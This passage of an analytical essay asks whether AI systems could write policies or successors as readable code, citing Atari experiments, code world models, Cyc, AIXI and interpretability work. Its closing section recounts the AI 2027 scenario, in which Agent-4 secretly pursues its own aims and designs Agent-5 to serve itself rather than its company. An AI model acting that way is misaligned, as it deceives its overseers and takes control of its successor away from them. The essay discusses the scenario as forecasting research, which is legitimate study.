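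In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An early version of the program stalled at 387 points because the ball, though still being returned, had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. Codex found this by looking at the video and the last few dozen moves. It added a rule that aims slightly off target when the score hasn't risen for a long time, and the score rose to 507.

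The next problem was that the paddle overshot fast, low balls and drifted away. Codex made the paddle aim for where the ball would be three steps later, which raised the score to 839. Late in the game, the deliberate mis-aiming was now pulling the paddle away from the ball, so Codex phased it out as the ball came close. Codex also corrected for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement. The program then scored the maximum of 864 in each of three games.

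This version read the positions of the ball and paddle from the console's memory. Codex later replaced that part with code that finds them by colour on the screen, and the new version scored 864 after 14,504 more steps. Weng warns that this doesn't mean Codex learned Breakout from images in 14,504 steps, because it had already worked out the strategy.

Rule-based AI has a poor reputation, and Weng attributes its past failures to the difficulty of maintaining rules by hand. A rule that fixed one case broke another, until nobody dared to delete anything. On this account, the rules were strong enough but took too much work to maintain, and coding agents have made that work easy. Weng concedes that an agent can also lose control of a program if it keeps adding rules and never simplifies.

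Breakout is a favourable case, so Weng ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games without human help. Each game got six runs, three working from screen images and three from the console's memory. Scores are scaled so that a human player gets 1. After about a million steps, the median for the image-based programs was 0.32, clearly above PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, at the same point. By about ten million steps PPO had overtaken them, with a median of 0.88 in one implementation and 0.92 in another, against 0.81 for the programs. Taking the best of the six runs for each game raises the programs' median to 1.18, but this means choosing runs after their scores are known. These figures don't include the computing power Codex used to read logs and write code.

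The programs did worst in games that require a long plan. In Montezuma's Revenge, one run reached 400 points, but its program essentially plays back one route of 86 preset manoeuvres without reacting to the screen.

Weng also doubts that an agent could write pure Python code to solve ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into many categories. A few lines of code can find the ball in Breakout because it is a patch of one colour. Codex managed with colour thresholds even in a first-person shooting game. No comparably short list of conditions separates photographs of one dog breed from those of another.

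### Writing a policy from the simulator's source code

Zhang, Cui and colleagues published the most systematic comparison so far, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, in November 2026. They gave Codex, this time running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of the simulated environments and asked it to write policies. Codex could test its programs in up to 1,600 attempted episodes per task and revise them after each test. The finished programs received only the inputs given to the networks they were compared with, and ran without any language model.

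The programs beat model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a world model, on 15 of 16 tasks. The tasks included small battles from the game StarCraft, grid mazes, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. In one battle, called corridor, six allied units face 24 enemies. The reinforcement learning network won none of its test games after two million training steps. GPT-6 Astra's programs won 99.3%, and the one Zhang and colleagues print is about 20 lines long. It sends each unit in a preset direction, moves the group until an enemy is close, and then has each unit attack the nearest, weakest enemy in range.

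The programs also needed less practice. In a maze with a locked door, GPT-6 Astra's program reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 environment steps. DreamerV3, which trains a network to predict the environment and then practises on those predictions, took 400,000. The advantage was smallest in two-legged walking, where the program needed 529,773 steps and PPO, another method for training networks, needed 633,333. Calls to GPT-6 Astra cost between about $1 and $26 per task.

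The figure of 15 out of 16 somewhat overstates how well the programs did. The model-free method was a weak baseline in the locked-door maze, where it never reached the target. Against networks that also learned a world model, the programs lost in four tasks, including both walking tasks.

Access to the source code also mattered less than the paper's title suggests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without giving the agent the code, its programs still beat model-free reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 tasks. Access helped most in the harder cases. On one kitchen task, where the agent had only recorded data, programs scored 96 when written with the code and 41 when written without it. In the ordinary tasks, GPT-6 Astra's general knowledge and a few hundred test runs seem to have been enough.

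A program written for one situation breaks easily when the situation changes. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the player's field of view in the mazes from seven squares across to five, success fell from 100% to between 0 and 1%. The agent restored it to nearly 100% with one revision, made without running anything. Such revisions were less reliable in StarCraft. The agent adapted a program written for eight marines against nine, and the adapted program won 94% of battles with 10 marines against 11 but none with 27 against 30. The agent can often repair a program faster than anyone could retrain a network, but only if somebody notices that the program needs repair.

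### Where the programs lose

Zhang and colleagues also tested offline tasks, in which the agent gets a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions itself. The programs scored higher than trained networks on mazes and kitchen tasks but lower on movement. On locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, they averaged 59.9, against 80.6 for the best trained network. On Adroit, a simulated robot hand, they averaged 17.4, against 34.8 for a network trained to copy the recorded actions.

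On some of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra stopped writing rules and fitted a statistical model to the recordings. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, with only 1% of the data available, it used kernel ridge regression, which predicts an action by combining the recorded actions from similar situations. The result scored 41.0, about the same as the recordings. It used related methods for a hopping robot and a two-legged walker. The instructions forbade neural networks but allowed other kinds of fitting, and the agent chose to learn a gait from data when it could have written one by hand.

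Reading the code of such a program explains only part of its behavior. One of the hopping programs drew on 48,000 recorded examples, which determine how the robot moves more than the code does. In that respect the program resembles a trained network, although no network was trained using gradients.

Some of the fitted programs performed poorly. For the walker, GPT-6 Astra selected a model that was better at predicting the recorded actions in situations that had turned out well. When Zhang and colleagues ran it, it scored 3.7, and the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 attempts. The model had learned to copy the actions recorded in those situations, but not how to reach them.

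*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) introduces a method called PromptPO and reports the same weakness under different conditions. Gemini 3 Pro received a description of what a policy can observe and do, plus the code of the reward function, but no information about how the environment responds. It wrote ten candidate policies per round. PromptPO ran them all and sent the best one's results back to Gemini with a request for improvements.

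PromptPO matched or beat the best of several reinforcement learning methods in 15 of 19 environments. In 11, it needed less than a tenth of the environment steps. The four losses were all in MuJoCo, where an action is a set of twisting forces on the joints. For these tasks, Gemini wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further a joint is from its target. The same kind of controller worked well for a robot arm whose actions specified how to move the hand. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill conclude that language models struggle with fine-grained control.

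Weng's results suggest a narrower conclusion. Codex also wrote a program for Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo robot with eight joints, but it reached a score that Weng considers typical of deep reinforcement learning only after Codex added a search. The first version used a rhythmic gait and scored 2,291, and much tuning raised this to 3,162. With the search, the program tests dozens of small corrections to the gait at every moment, simulates the physics a few steps ahead, and carries out the first move of the best-scoring sequence. This raised the average to just over 6,000. A similar program did well on HalfCheetah.

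Neither Gemini nor GPT-6 Astra had that advantage on their MuJoCo tasks. Gemini got no description of the physics, and GPT-6 Astra could read the simulator's code but not run it. The programs seem to lack a good gait that somebody can simply write down, and a fast, accurate simulator can partly make up for that. Using a simulator this way also makes the comparison of step counts misleading, because the logged count excludes simulated steps. Codex logged about 106,000 environment steps for Ant. With 48 candidate corrections and eight steps of lookahead, settings it used partway through, a single episode of 1,000 moves takes about 384,000 simulated steps.

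Knowledge from pretraining complicates all these comparisons. The reinforcement learning networks started from random weights, while the language models had been trained on much of the internet, including documentation for many of the same benchmarks. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that Gemini had reproduced the layout of a standard maze from memory, so they had to design a new one. They accept that the comparison is unequal, but argue that it is still the right one for somebody who only wants a working policy. It is also the right one for an AI deciding how to build something, since the AI already has its pretraining.

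### Writing the rules of a game and searching them

Fixed rules for choosing moves work poorly in a game such as Connect Four, because a good move depends on what the opponent could do next. An AI can instead write code that describes how the game works and leave the choice of moves to a search algorithm. This code is called a code world model. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) defined it as a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over.

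Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied the idea to ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that no model could have read about them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A player that picks moves at random plays five games, and the system records every state, move and reward.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the recordings and the rules in English, and writes Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the end of the game and the reward.
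3. The system checks the functions against the recordings and sends any errors back to Gemini, until the code passes every test or the budget runs out.
4. An existing search algorithm uses the finished code to choose moves in real matches.

For games with full information, the algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search. It plays out 1,000 simulated continuations before each move and keeps a running average of the results. To decide which move to explore next in a given position, the common version of the algorithm computes for each move

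priority = average result so far + c × √(ln N / n)

*N* is the number of times the search has visited the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried the move there, and *c* is a constant. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and *c* is 1.4. A move tried 60 times, with an average result of 0.6, has a priority of about 0.99. A move tried only ten times, with an average of 0.5, has a priority of about 1.45, so the search explores that one next. As a move's count grows, the second term shrinks and the priority depends mostly on the average result.

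That average estimates expected utility, with the reward function supplying the utilities and the simulated games approximating the probabilities. This kind of player is therefore an explicit maximizer.

In all five games with full information, the search that used Gemini's code beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and played about as well as the same search with the true rules. Results were more mixed in the five games with hidden cards, where Gemini also had to write a function that guesses what the hidden cards might be. The search matched or beat Gemini in four of them and lost at an invented game called Hand of War. It beat Gemini at gin rummy mainly because Gemini played badly. After 500 attempts, Gemini's gin rummy code still got roughly a fifth of the recorded transitions wrong, which Lehrach and colleagues blame on the game's complicated scoring.

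*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the Connect Four experiment, and the searching player won 29 games to 1 against the language model that had written its rules. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. But a verified world model can still lose, because the tests cover only recorded positions, and a search that looks at thousands of continuations may well reach others where the code is wrong.

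In Lehrach and colleagues' code world model system, Gemini wrote only part of the explicit maximizer. It translated the objective from rules it had been given, and people supplied the search algorithm. PromptPO produced a smaller but more complete example. Five of its environments were random ten-by-ten grids, where some squares are walls, some trap the player for a while and some end the game. Gemini wrote a planner for these without being asked, using either Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, or value iteration. The program reruns its planner before every move.

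Value iteration works out how much each square is worth:

value of a square = highest, over the possible moves, of (reward + expected value of the next square)

In these grids, each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 1,000. Suppose the next square on the route is worth 996. An ordinary square just before it is worth 995. A sticky square in the same place, which the player escapes only half the time, is worth −1 + 0.5 × 996 + 0.5 × its own value, which comes to 994. The program would go through the sticky square if avoiding it took two extra moves. It estimates the escape probabilities from experience, because nobody told Gemini what each type of square does.

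The program matched the best reinforcement learning method on all five grids, though both failed on two of them. To earn the reward there, the player first had to visit two special squares in the right order, and neither method discovered this. A planner can't find a route that depends on a rule missing from its model of the world. Once Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill told Gemini about the squares, it wrote a policy that visited them.

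### Code that checks a language model, or replaces it

Sometimes a task doesn't justify writing a full world model. In a chess competition between language models, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the model write a program that only checks whether a move is legal and prompts the model for another if it isn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote such programs for 145 text-based games, after 14.5 rounds of revision on average, and none of them let an illegal move through in tests.

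With the checkers, the small model won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38%. The language model still chose every move, so the checkers are a scaffold, like the ones AIDE² rewrote, and don't replace the network.

Lou and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that choose the moves in 16 single-player games without calling a language model. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. They cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640. Although the programs had the higher average, GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in only three, with ties in the other eight. The comparison was again with general language models, which later models have overtaken, and not with networks trained for these games.

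Lou and colleagues didn't try this with two-player games, where a program would need to search through the opponent's replies. Their co-author Kevin Murphy compares the options in his slides, *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (2026). He says a fixed program works well in simple environments but struggles against opponents. A world model with a search handles opponents, but reliable world models are hard to write for complex text games, and searching them can be slow. For those more complicated environments, he recommends a language model with a checker, which means relying on a trained network again.

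### AlphaEvolve

The systems described so far write programs that play games or control simulated robots. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, writes programs for mathematics and engineering. It keeps a population of programs and updates it in rounds. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in each round a language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user normally provides, scores the new versions.

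AlphaTensor, an earlier system, needed reinforcement learning designed for a single mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve works on any problem where a computer can score the answers, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts the two as a specialist and a generalist. AlphaEvolve has been applied to hardware circuits, compiler output and, as *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) notes, the scheduling of work in data centres.

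A company might prefer code to a trained policy for scheduling work in a data centre, even if both perform equally well, because engineers can read the code before they deploy it and correct it if it goes wrong. An AI that wanted to predict its successor's behaviour might value readable code for the same reason.

Designing the evaluator takes more work than the description of AlphaEvolve suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) examined how experts used the system for mathematical research. The language model did the programming, but the experts spent many months finding out, largely by trial and error, which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions.

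### Few of the programs maximize anything

How a program picks its next action while running determines whether it is an explicit maximizer. Most of these programs are not.

| Task | How the program picks an action | Does it search for the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | predicts where the ball will land and applies rules | no |
| Montezuma's Revenge | plays back 86 preset manoeuvres | no |
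| StarCraft battles | compares distances and health with thresholds | no |
| Robot arm | pushes in proportion to the remaining distance | no |
| Hopping robot, from recordings | combines actions from similar recorded situations | no |
| Text games with a checker | a language model proposes, code rejects illegal moves | no |
| Ant and HalfCheetah, with a simulator | follows a gait and corrects it by a short search | partly |
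| Random grids | plans over the whole grid before every move | yes |
| Board and card games | tree search through written rules | yes |

The Breakout program more than doubled its score, from 387 to the maximum, without an explicit objective in its code. The code refers to the score only to decide when to switch tactics. Omohundro expected self-improvement to end in an explicit utility function, but that did not happen here. In Ant, by contrast, the largest gains came once the program began scoring predicted outcomes. The AI seems to have added search where it had a usable model of the environment and looking ahead improved results, and otherwise to have used only rules. That is an engineering decision about each task, and it gives no sign of a general tendency towards maximizing.

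Sometimes the maximizing happens only while the AI is writing the program. For one maze, GPT-6 Astra fitted a simple model of how the player moves. It then used the model to compare nine controllers from 2,970 starting positions and kept the one that scored best under pessimistic assumptions. That controller just follows waypoints and brakes before corners. It doesn't contain the score used to select it, just as a trained network doesn't contain its loss.

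### What the programs depend on

In each of these experiments, the AI had a score to aim for, such as points in Breakout or a win in Connect Four, and people almost always supplied it. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that PromptPO would do poorly if the reward were itself a neural network, such as one trained on human preferences, because a language model could not read it and reason about it. Assistants are commonly post-trained with rewards of that kind.

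The environments were also small, or at least easy to describe. A program could usually restart them at will and try again within seconds. Even an ordinary card game, gin rummy, was too complicated for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is much less clear whether an AI could write a program to do the open-ended work of a general assistant.

The experiments also didn't let the AI choose freely between code and training. Weng prohibited training a neural network, as did Zhang and colleagues, and PromptPO asked for a Python policy. The post-training experiments had the opposite limitation, since an agent could submit only a trained model. Together, the two sets of results show that AI systems can write a program or train a model when told to.

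A trained network wrote every one of these programs. The 20 lines that won the corridor battle run without GPT-6 Astra, which wrote them, but it has to rewrite them when the situation changes. Researchers are also training networks specifically to write such programs, as in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026).

The people who build these systems mostly don't expect code to replace training. Weng proposes that programs should handle new experience quickly and turn it into clean data, which developers would periodically use to update a neural network. Lou and colleagues want to distil the skills of their game-playing programs back into the language model that wrote them, so that the system becomes "recursively self-improving". In both plans, the AI writes code and its successor is a neural network that learns from that code.

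## Could a general-purpose successor be written out as code?

Nobody has yet written a readable program that can do the open-ended work of a language model, and it is unclear whether an AI could write one. The cost of programming used to be reason enough to rule it out, but AI systems have made writing code much cheaper. The main obstacle now is that nobody knows what such a program should contain.

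The AI-written programs that beat trained networks did so at tasks like Breakout and small StarCraft battles, where a page or two can describe everything that matters. A general-purpose successor would also have to handle tax law, photographs of machine parts and requests its makers never thought of.

### How many lines would it take?

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that 60 people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might write the program for an intelligent machine in 50 years if they threw nothing away. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, puts the size of that program at about a billion bits, which he thinks was probably too low. Turing preferred to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then teach it. Hall estimates that the teaching would take less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

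Researchers can make a newer estimate by measuring how much knowledge the weights of trained networks store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for up to 20 million people, with facts such as "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996". They trained networks from scratch on these texts, then calculated the smallest number of bits a network must hold to recall the facts as accurately as it did. With enough training, networks of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at that rate, 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

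Suppose, purely for illustration, that a program had to hold everything that a network with a trillion weights could store:

- 1 trillion weights × 2 bits = 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes
- 250 gigabytes ÷ 40 bytes per line = about 6 billion lines
- 6 billion lines × $0.15 per line = nearly $1 billion

The price per line comes from a 2026 project in which GitHub had AI agents rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the result as 800,000 lines of Rust, a programming language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the AI bill at around $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and says Toub also spent roughly three weeks of his own time. The price doesn't seem unusual. A similar rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, added more than a million lines for an estimated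 $165,000 (Willison, 2026).

At 15 cents a line, writing Turing's billion bits as code would cost less than half a million dollars. The modern estimate is 2,000 times larger, but at the same rate the code would still cost less than $1 billion, which the biggest AI companies could afford.

The $1 billion figure could easily be too low, because source code is repetitive and a 40-byte line carries much less than 40 bytes of information. If the code compresses to a quarter of its size, holding the same knowledge takes four times as many lines, about 25 billion, and costs nearly $4 billion. Networks may also store more than 2 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 4.

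The estimate could also be much too high. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Mixing in seven parts of useless text for each part of useful text cut the capacity for useful facts by up to a factor of 20. A network trained on the open internet probably stores well under 2 bits per parameter.

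More importantly, facts don't have to be code. Li tested language models on up to 1,400 questions about mostly obscure facts, such as the year an institution was founded. A year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to record and can't be derived from other knowledge. Newer models recalled no more of these facts than older models of the same size, even though reasoning ability per weight has been doubling about every three and a half months. An AI could therefore put the facts in a database, since 250 gigabytes fits on a cheap disk, and write code only for the skills. Nobody knows how long that code would be, but it might be a small fraction of 6 billion lines.

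The weakest number in the estimate is the 15 cents per line, because GitHub's agents were translating a program that already worked and could read the old code to find out what the new code should do. Engineer's Codex points out that this makes a rewrite especially suitable for agents, and that new software is harder because there is often no way to verify the result. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. An AI writing a general-purpose successor would have no old program to translate. It would first have to work out what a competent mind knows about mortgages, sarcasm and wet floors, and the 15 cents doesn't include that work.

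### Cyc

The largest attempt to write general knowledge by hand was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat had earlier built AM and Eurisko, two programs that discovered concepts and rules for themselves. Hall says they came closest to the self-improving learning that researchers wanted, but that both stopped making progress after a promising start. Lenat concluded that such programs lacked common sense, and he set out to supply it as statements in formal logic, such as "every tree is a plant" and "dead people stay dead".

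A 2025 history of Cyc by Yuxi Liu puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point. Businesses and government agencies used it for particular jobs, but it didn't become a general reasoner, and language models trained on ordinary text were later able to discuss a wider range of subjects.

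Cyc is good evidence that people can't write out common sense at a price anyone would pay, but weaker evidence that AI systems can't. Each of Cyc's statements cost nearly $7. At GitHub's rate of 15 cents a line, 30 million lines would cost $4.5 million, so an AI could repeat the whole project for the price of a few engineers, and could do it many times with different designs. But Cyc was still incomplete after 30 million statements, and its history doesn't show whether 300 million would have been enough.

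### Perception and the bitter lesson

A logical statement about petals is no use to a machine that can't find a petal in a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and almost all of them change when the camera moves slightly or a cloud covers the sun. A programmer has to define "petal" in terms of those numbers. People can recognise a petal, but they don't know how they do it, so they have no procedure to write down.

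For decades, researchers tried to write computer vision out as code, with programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes, and small patches with distinctive patterns. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, notes that the field has discarded all of these methods. Modern networks keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as that the same small filter is worth applying everywhere in the image, and learn the rest.

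Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers have spent 70 years repeatedly building their own knowledge into systems. This helps for a while, but then progress levels off and somebody overtakes them with a general method that uses far more computing power. Starting in the 1970s, statistical methods beat speech recognition programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The same happened in chess in 1997 and in Go about 20 years later. In his view, this happens because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so developers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

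This counts heavily against a successor made of billions of lines of written knowledge, but much less against an explicit maximizer. Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computing power, learning and search, and search is ordinary written code. The machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, with little learning. But it had exact rules for predicting the result of every move, and a general-purpose successor would have no such rules for its actions.

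The scope of the bitter lesson is also somewhat uncertain. Rogers (2026) separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. In the cases behind the soft reading, people wrote the knowledge, and people are slow. An AI that continuously writes, tests and rewrites rules is turning computing power into code, so its output should improve as computing gets cheaper. AI-written rules may therefore be among the approaches the lesson favors. The Atari results were mixed on this point, since the AI-written programs' early lead over reinforcement learning didn't last.

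### The cost of exact search

Could a short program skip the written knowledge and work everything out by search? AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, shows what this would involve. AIXI starts with no facts about the world. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, throws out those that contradict its observations so far, and gives the survivors weights that favour short programs:

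weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

It then chooses the course of action with the highest expected reward under those weights.

Suppose only two programs fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, so the weights are 8/9 and 1/9 when scaled to add up to 1. The agent can gamble, which earns nothing if the shorter program is right and 9 points if the longer one is, or it can play safe and earn 2 points either way. The gamble earns 8/9 × 0 + 1/9 × 9 = 1 point on average, so the agent plays safe.

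AIXI is as pure an explicit maximizer as anyone has defined, and its definition fits on one line, but no computer can run it. Completing its list of programs would require determining whether a program that is still running will ever produce its next output, and Turing proved that no general method can decide such questions. Hall discusses the prediction half of the theory, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed earlier. The prediction half is guaranteed to find every regularity in the data only because it is uncomputable, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations.

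The approximations quickly require enormous amounts of computation. Hutter described a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and runs each for a fixed time. The work for each decision doubles with every bit added to the maximum length. At 1,000 bits, about three lines of ordinary code, there are around 10^301 programs to consider, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

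Practical versions therefore consider a much narrower set of programs. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one that learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a cut-down Pac-Man. Hall describes a general trade-off in which methods with strong built-in assumptions break easily outside their domain, while methods with weak ones fail on problems of any real size. Cyc's engineers faced the same trade-off, and added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules because general logical inference was so slow. A maximizer that has to act today needs a good world model and a good sense of which options deserve attention, and somebody has to write that knowledge or a network has to learn it.

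### Rules that interfere with each other

In one story about Cyc, its knowledge base included the fact that people have no electrical parts. The system then processed text about a man named Fred, who was shaving with an electric razor. It treated Fred and his razor as a single object, inferred that the object had electrical parts, and generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Each rule it used was reasonable, but combining them produced nonsense.

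A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and 30 million form about 450 trillion. The two rules in most pairs never affect each other, but the author can't tell in advance which ones will. Codex had the same problem in Breakout when one of its earlier fixes backfired, but it could find the conflict by replaying the game and checking the score. For a general-purpose assistant, no replay covers everything people might ask.

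Training is also subject to interference, but each gradient step adjusts the weights together to reduce the error on a whole batch of examples, so a change that helps one case at the expense of many others tends not to last. Side effects that nobody measures can still persist. In the post-training experiments, several models became less safe while their developers were working on other things.

### What AI labour changes

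The case for plain code has become stronger since expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules in fields like medicine. Weng thinks those systems failed because they needed too much maintenance. AI agents can now do that work.

Agents have also removed another barrier. Early AI researchers hoped that programs would extend themselves by writing more code, but Hall reports that this field, automatic programming, had largely disappeared by 2007. One explanation he passes on is that a program can't turn a short description into working code without broad knowledge of the real world. Language models have much of that knowledge.

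A 2024 proposal called constructability builds on these changes. Its proponents want AI systems to write other AI systems in plain code, in this way:

1. Developers start with a simple program, which may use small neural networks for tasks such as finding shapes in images.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code, to add a skill or correct a mistake.
3. Automatic tests, simulations and reviewers, both human and AI, check the change before it goes in.
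4. The process repeats, and written code gradually takes over work that the networks did.

They mostly have in mind specialised programs that work together, because they consider a fully autonomous general agent too dangerous even if its code is readable. In their most ambitious version, a language model writes its own successor in plain code.

They also give a much lower estimate of the size. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines each, that makes 100 million lines, which would cost $15 million at GitHub's rate. The weak assumption is ten lines per concept. That may be plenty for a concept like "prime number", but decades of work on computer vision suggest that it is nowhere near enough for "petal".

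GitHub's rewrite shows that steps 2 and 3 can work on a large program. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) puts the whole job at about 14.5 weeks. Again, though, the team could use the old program to see what each new component should do.

The proponents' best historical example is the chess program Stockfish. It gained more than 700 rating points without neural networks, enough to score about 98% against the older version, while its code stayed about the same length. But in 2020 its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, because it made the program stronger, and they later deleted the hand-written judgement. The search is still written code. Stockfish therefore supports both the idea that people can improve a plain program for years and the idea that learned judgement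 eventually beats written judgement.

Constructability's own prototype tries to recognise one kind of flower by finding the petals and the centre and combining them. It scored just under 80% on a test where guessing would get 50%, while an ordinary network of similar size scored 92%. The parts that found petals and centres were small trained networks. The proponents call the approach speculative and say the test would be whether plain code could beat AlphaZero at Go or match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text, both of which are much harder than winning at Connect Four.

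Supporters of plain code value it largely because people can inspect it, but that advantage shrinks as programs grow. Jovanović titles one part of his account "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust". Someone reading one line per second without sleep would need about nine days to read that many lines, and about 200 years to read six billion. An inspector would have to rely on other AI systems to read most of the code, and a skilled programmer can hide harmful behaviour in lines that look innocent. Still, the inspector could search the code, test any part separately and see exactly what changed between versions. Current tools allow much less than that with a trained network.

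### Extracting a program from a trained network

An AI that doesn't know how to write its successor as code could train a network and then translate what the network learned into code. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark proposed this method with Steve Omohundro, who also forecast explicit maximizers. Developers train a network as usual. AI tools then work out what algorithm the network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and look for a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification. The proof may be very hard to find, but a small, simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

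This approach deals with the worst problem in the cost estimate, because the network already has what the code should contain. It is unclear whether anyone can extract it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's weights produce its answers, is trying to, but its clearest successes involve small networks with simple tasks.

Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress Measures for Grokking* (2023), took apart a small network that had learned to add numbers on a circle of 113 positions, much as a clock adds hours on a circle of 12. On this circle, 100 + 50 gives 37, because counting starts again after 113. The network turned out to represent each number as an angle. It combined the two angles using rules from trigonometry, in effect computing

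cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

and then picked the position that best matched the combined angle. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by examining the weights and by removing parts of the computation to see what broke. A programmer would do the same job in one short line: add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113.

That analysis took a lot of human work. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues automated the whole process for another kind of small network. Their system, MIPS, trains a network on a task such as adding two binary numbers, then simplifies it. It looks for whole numbers or yes-or-no values encoded in the network's internal state, finds formulas that connect them, and turns the result into a Python program. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed when asked to write the program directly. All 62 were short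 algorithmic exercises with exact answers.

Large language models are much harder to write out as code. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models produced particular answers, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace explains only one answer and can't replace the network that produced it.

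People who expect extraction to scale argue that a network is a mathematical function like any other, and that training finds clumsy algorithms because it can improve only by small steps. Nanda's network supports them, since a one-line program does its job perfectly. Sceptics reply that arithmetic is a special case because it follows a few exact rules, and that most thinking depends on huge numbers of loose associations, for which a network may already be close to the most compact form. Li's results support the sceptics about facts but the optimists about skills, which keep fitting into fewer weights. However, skills that fit into a smaller network wouldn't necessarily fit into code that anyone could read.

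A program extracted from a network also loses the network's ability to keep learning from new examples. To update it, its makers would need to add a written method for learning or train a network again.

### Agent-4 and Agent-5

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast in which a cleaner design replaces training. In this scenario, a company's AI, Agent-4, takes over most of the company's research and secretly has its own aims. In the branch where the company keeps using Agent-4, Agent-4 has to design a successor, Agent-5, and wants it to serve Agent-4's interests and ignore the company's.

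Agent-4 is a trained network with what *AI 2027* calls "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics", and it doesn't know which of its preferences are its real goals. It puts off most of that question and builds Agent-5 around one goal, which is to make the world safe for Agent-4. To do so it has 300,000 copies of itself, working at 60 times human speed. The scenario suggests how they might proceed:

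1. They run huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks to learn how networks work.
2. They turn tiny networks into efficient, understandable programs, for tasks like recognising images or predicting text as well as GPT-2.
3. They find out which of these techniques still work on bigger networks.
4. They use those techniques to identify the important circuits in Agent-4.

The product is "somewhere between a neural net and a traditional computer program", with many of the weights rewritten as code that is readable but long and obscure. Kokotajlo and colleagues write elsewhere in the scenario that neural networks would still be involved.

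They give two reasons why this would make Agent-5 more capable. Gradient descent makes small changes that help immediately, so it can get stuck with a design that only a large change would improve, much as evolution is stuck with the awkward layout of the human eye. A designer who understood the network could make the large change. Networks also tend to learn many narrow tricks where one general method would do. For example, language models are much worse at arithmetic than a calculator, but a designer could build a calculator into the network.

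Both reasons are plausible for parts of a network. They don't establish that most of a network can become code, which the scenario simply assumes. Step 2 alone would pass the GPT-2 half of constructability's test. Kokotajlo and colleagues are open about how speculative this is, and compare predicting the strategy of such systems to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario does show how premise 2 of the four-step forecast could fail: AI systems might train their successors for several generations and then stop, once they understood networks well enough to redesign them. (Whether a real AI would want to is a separate question.)

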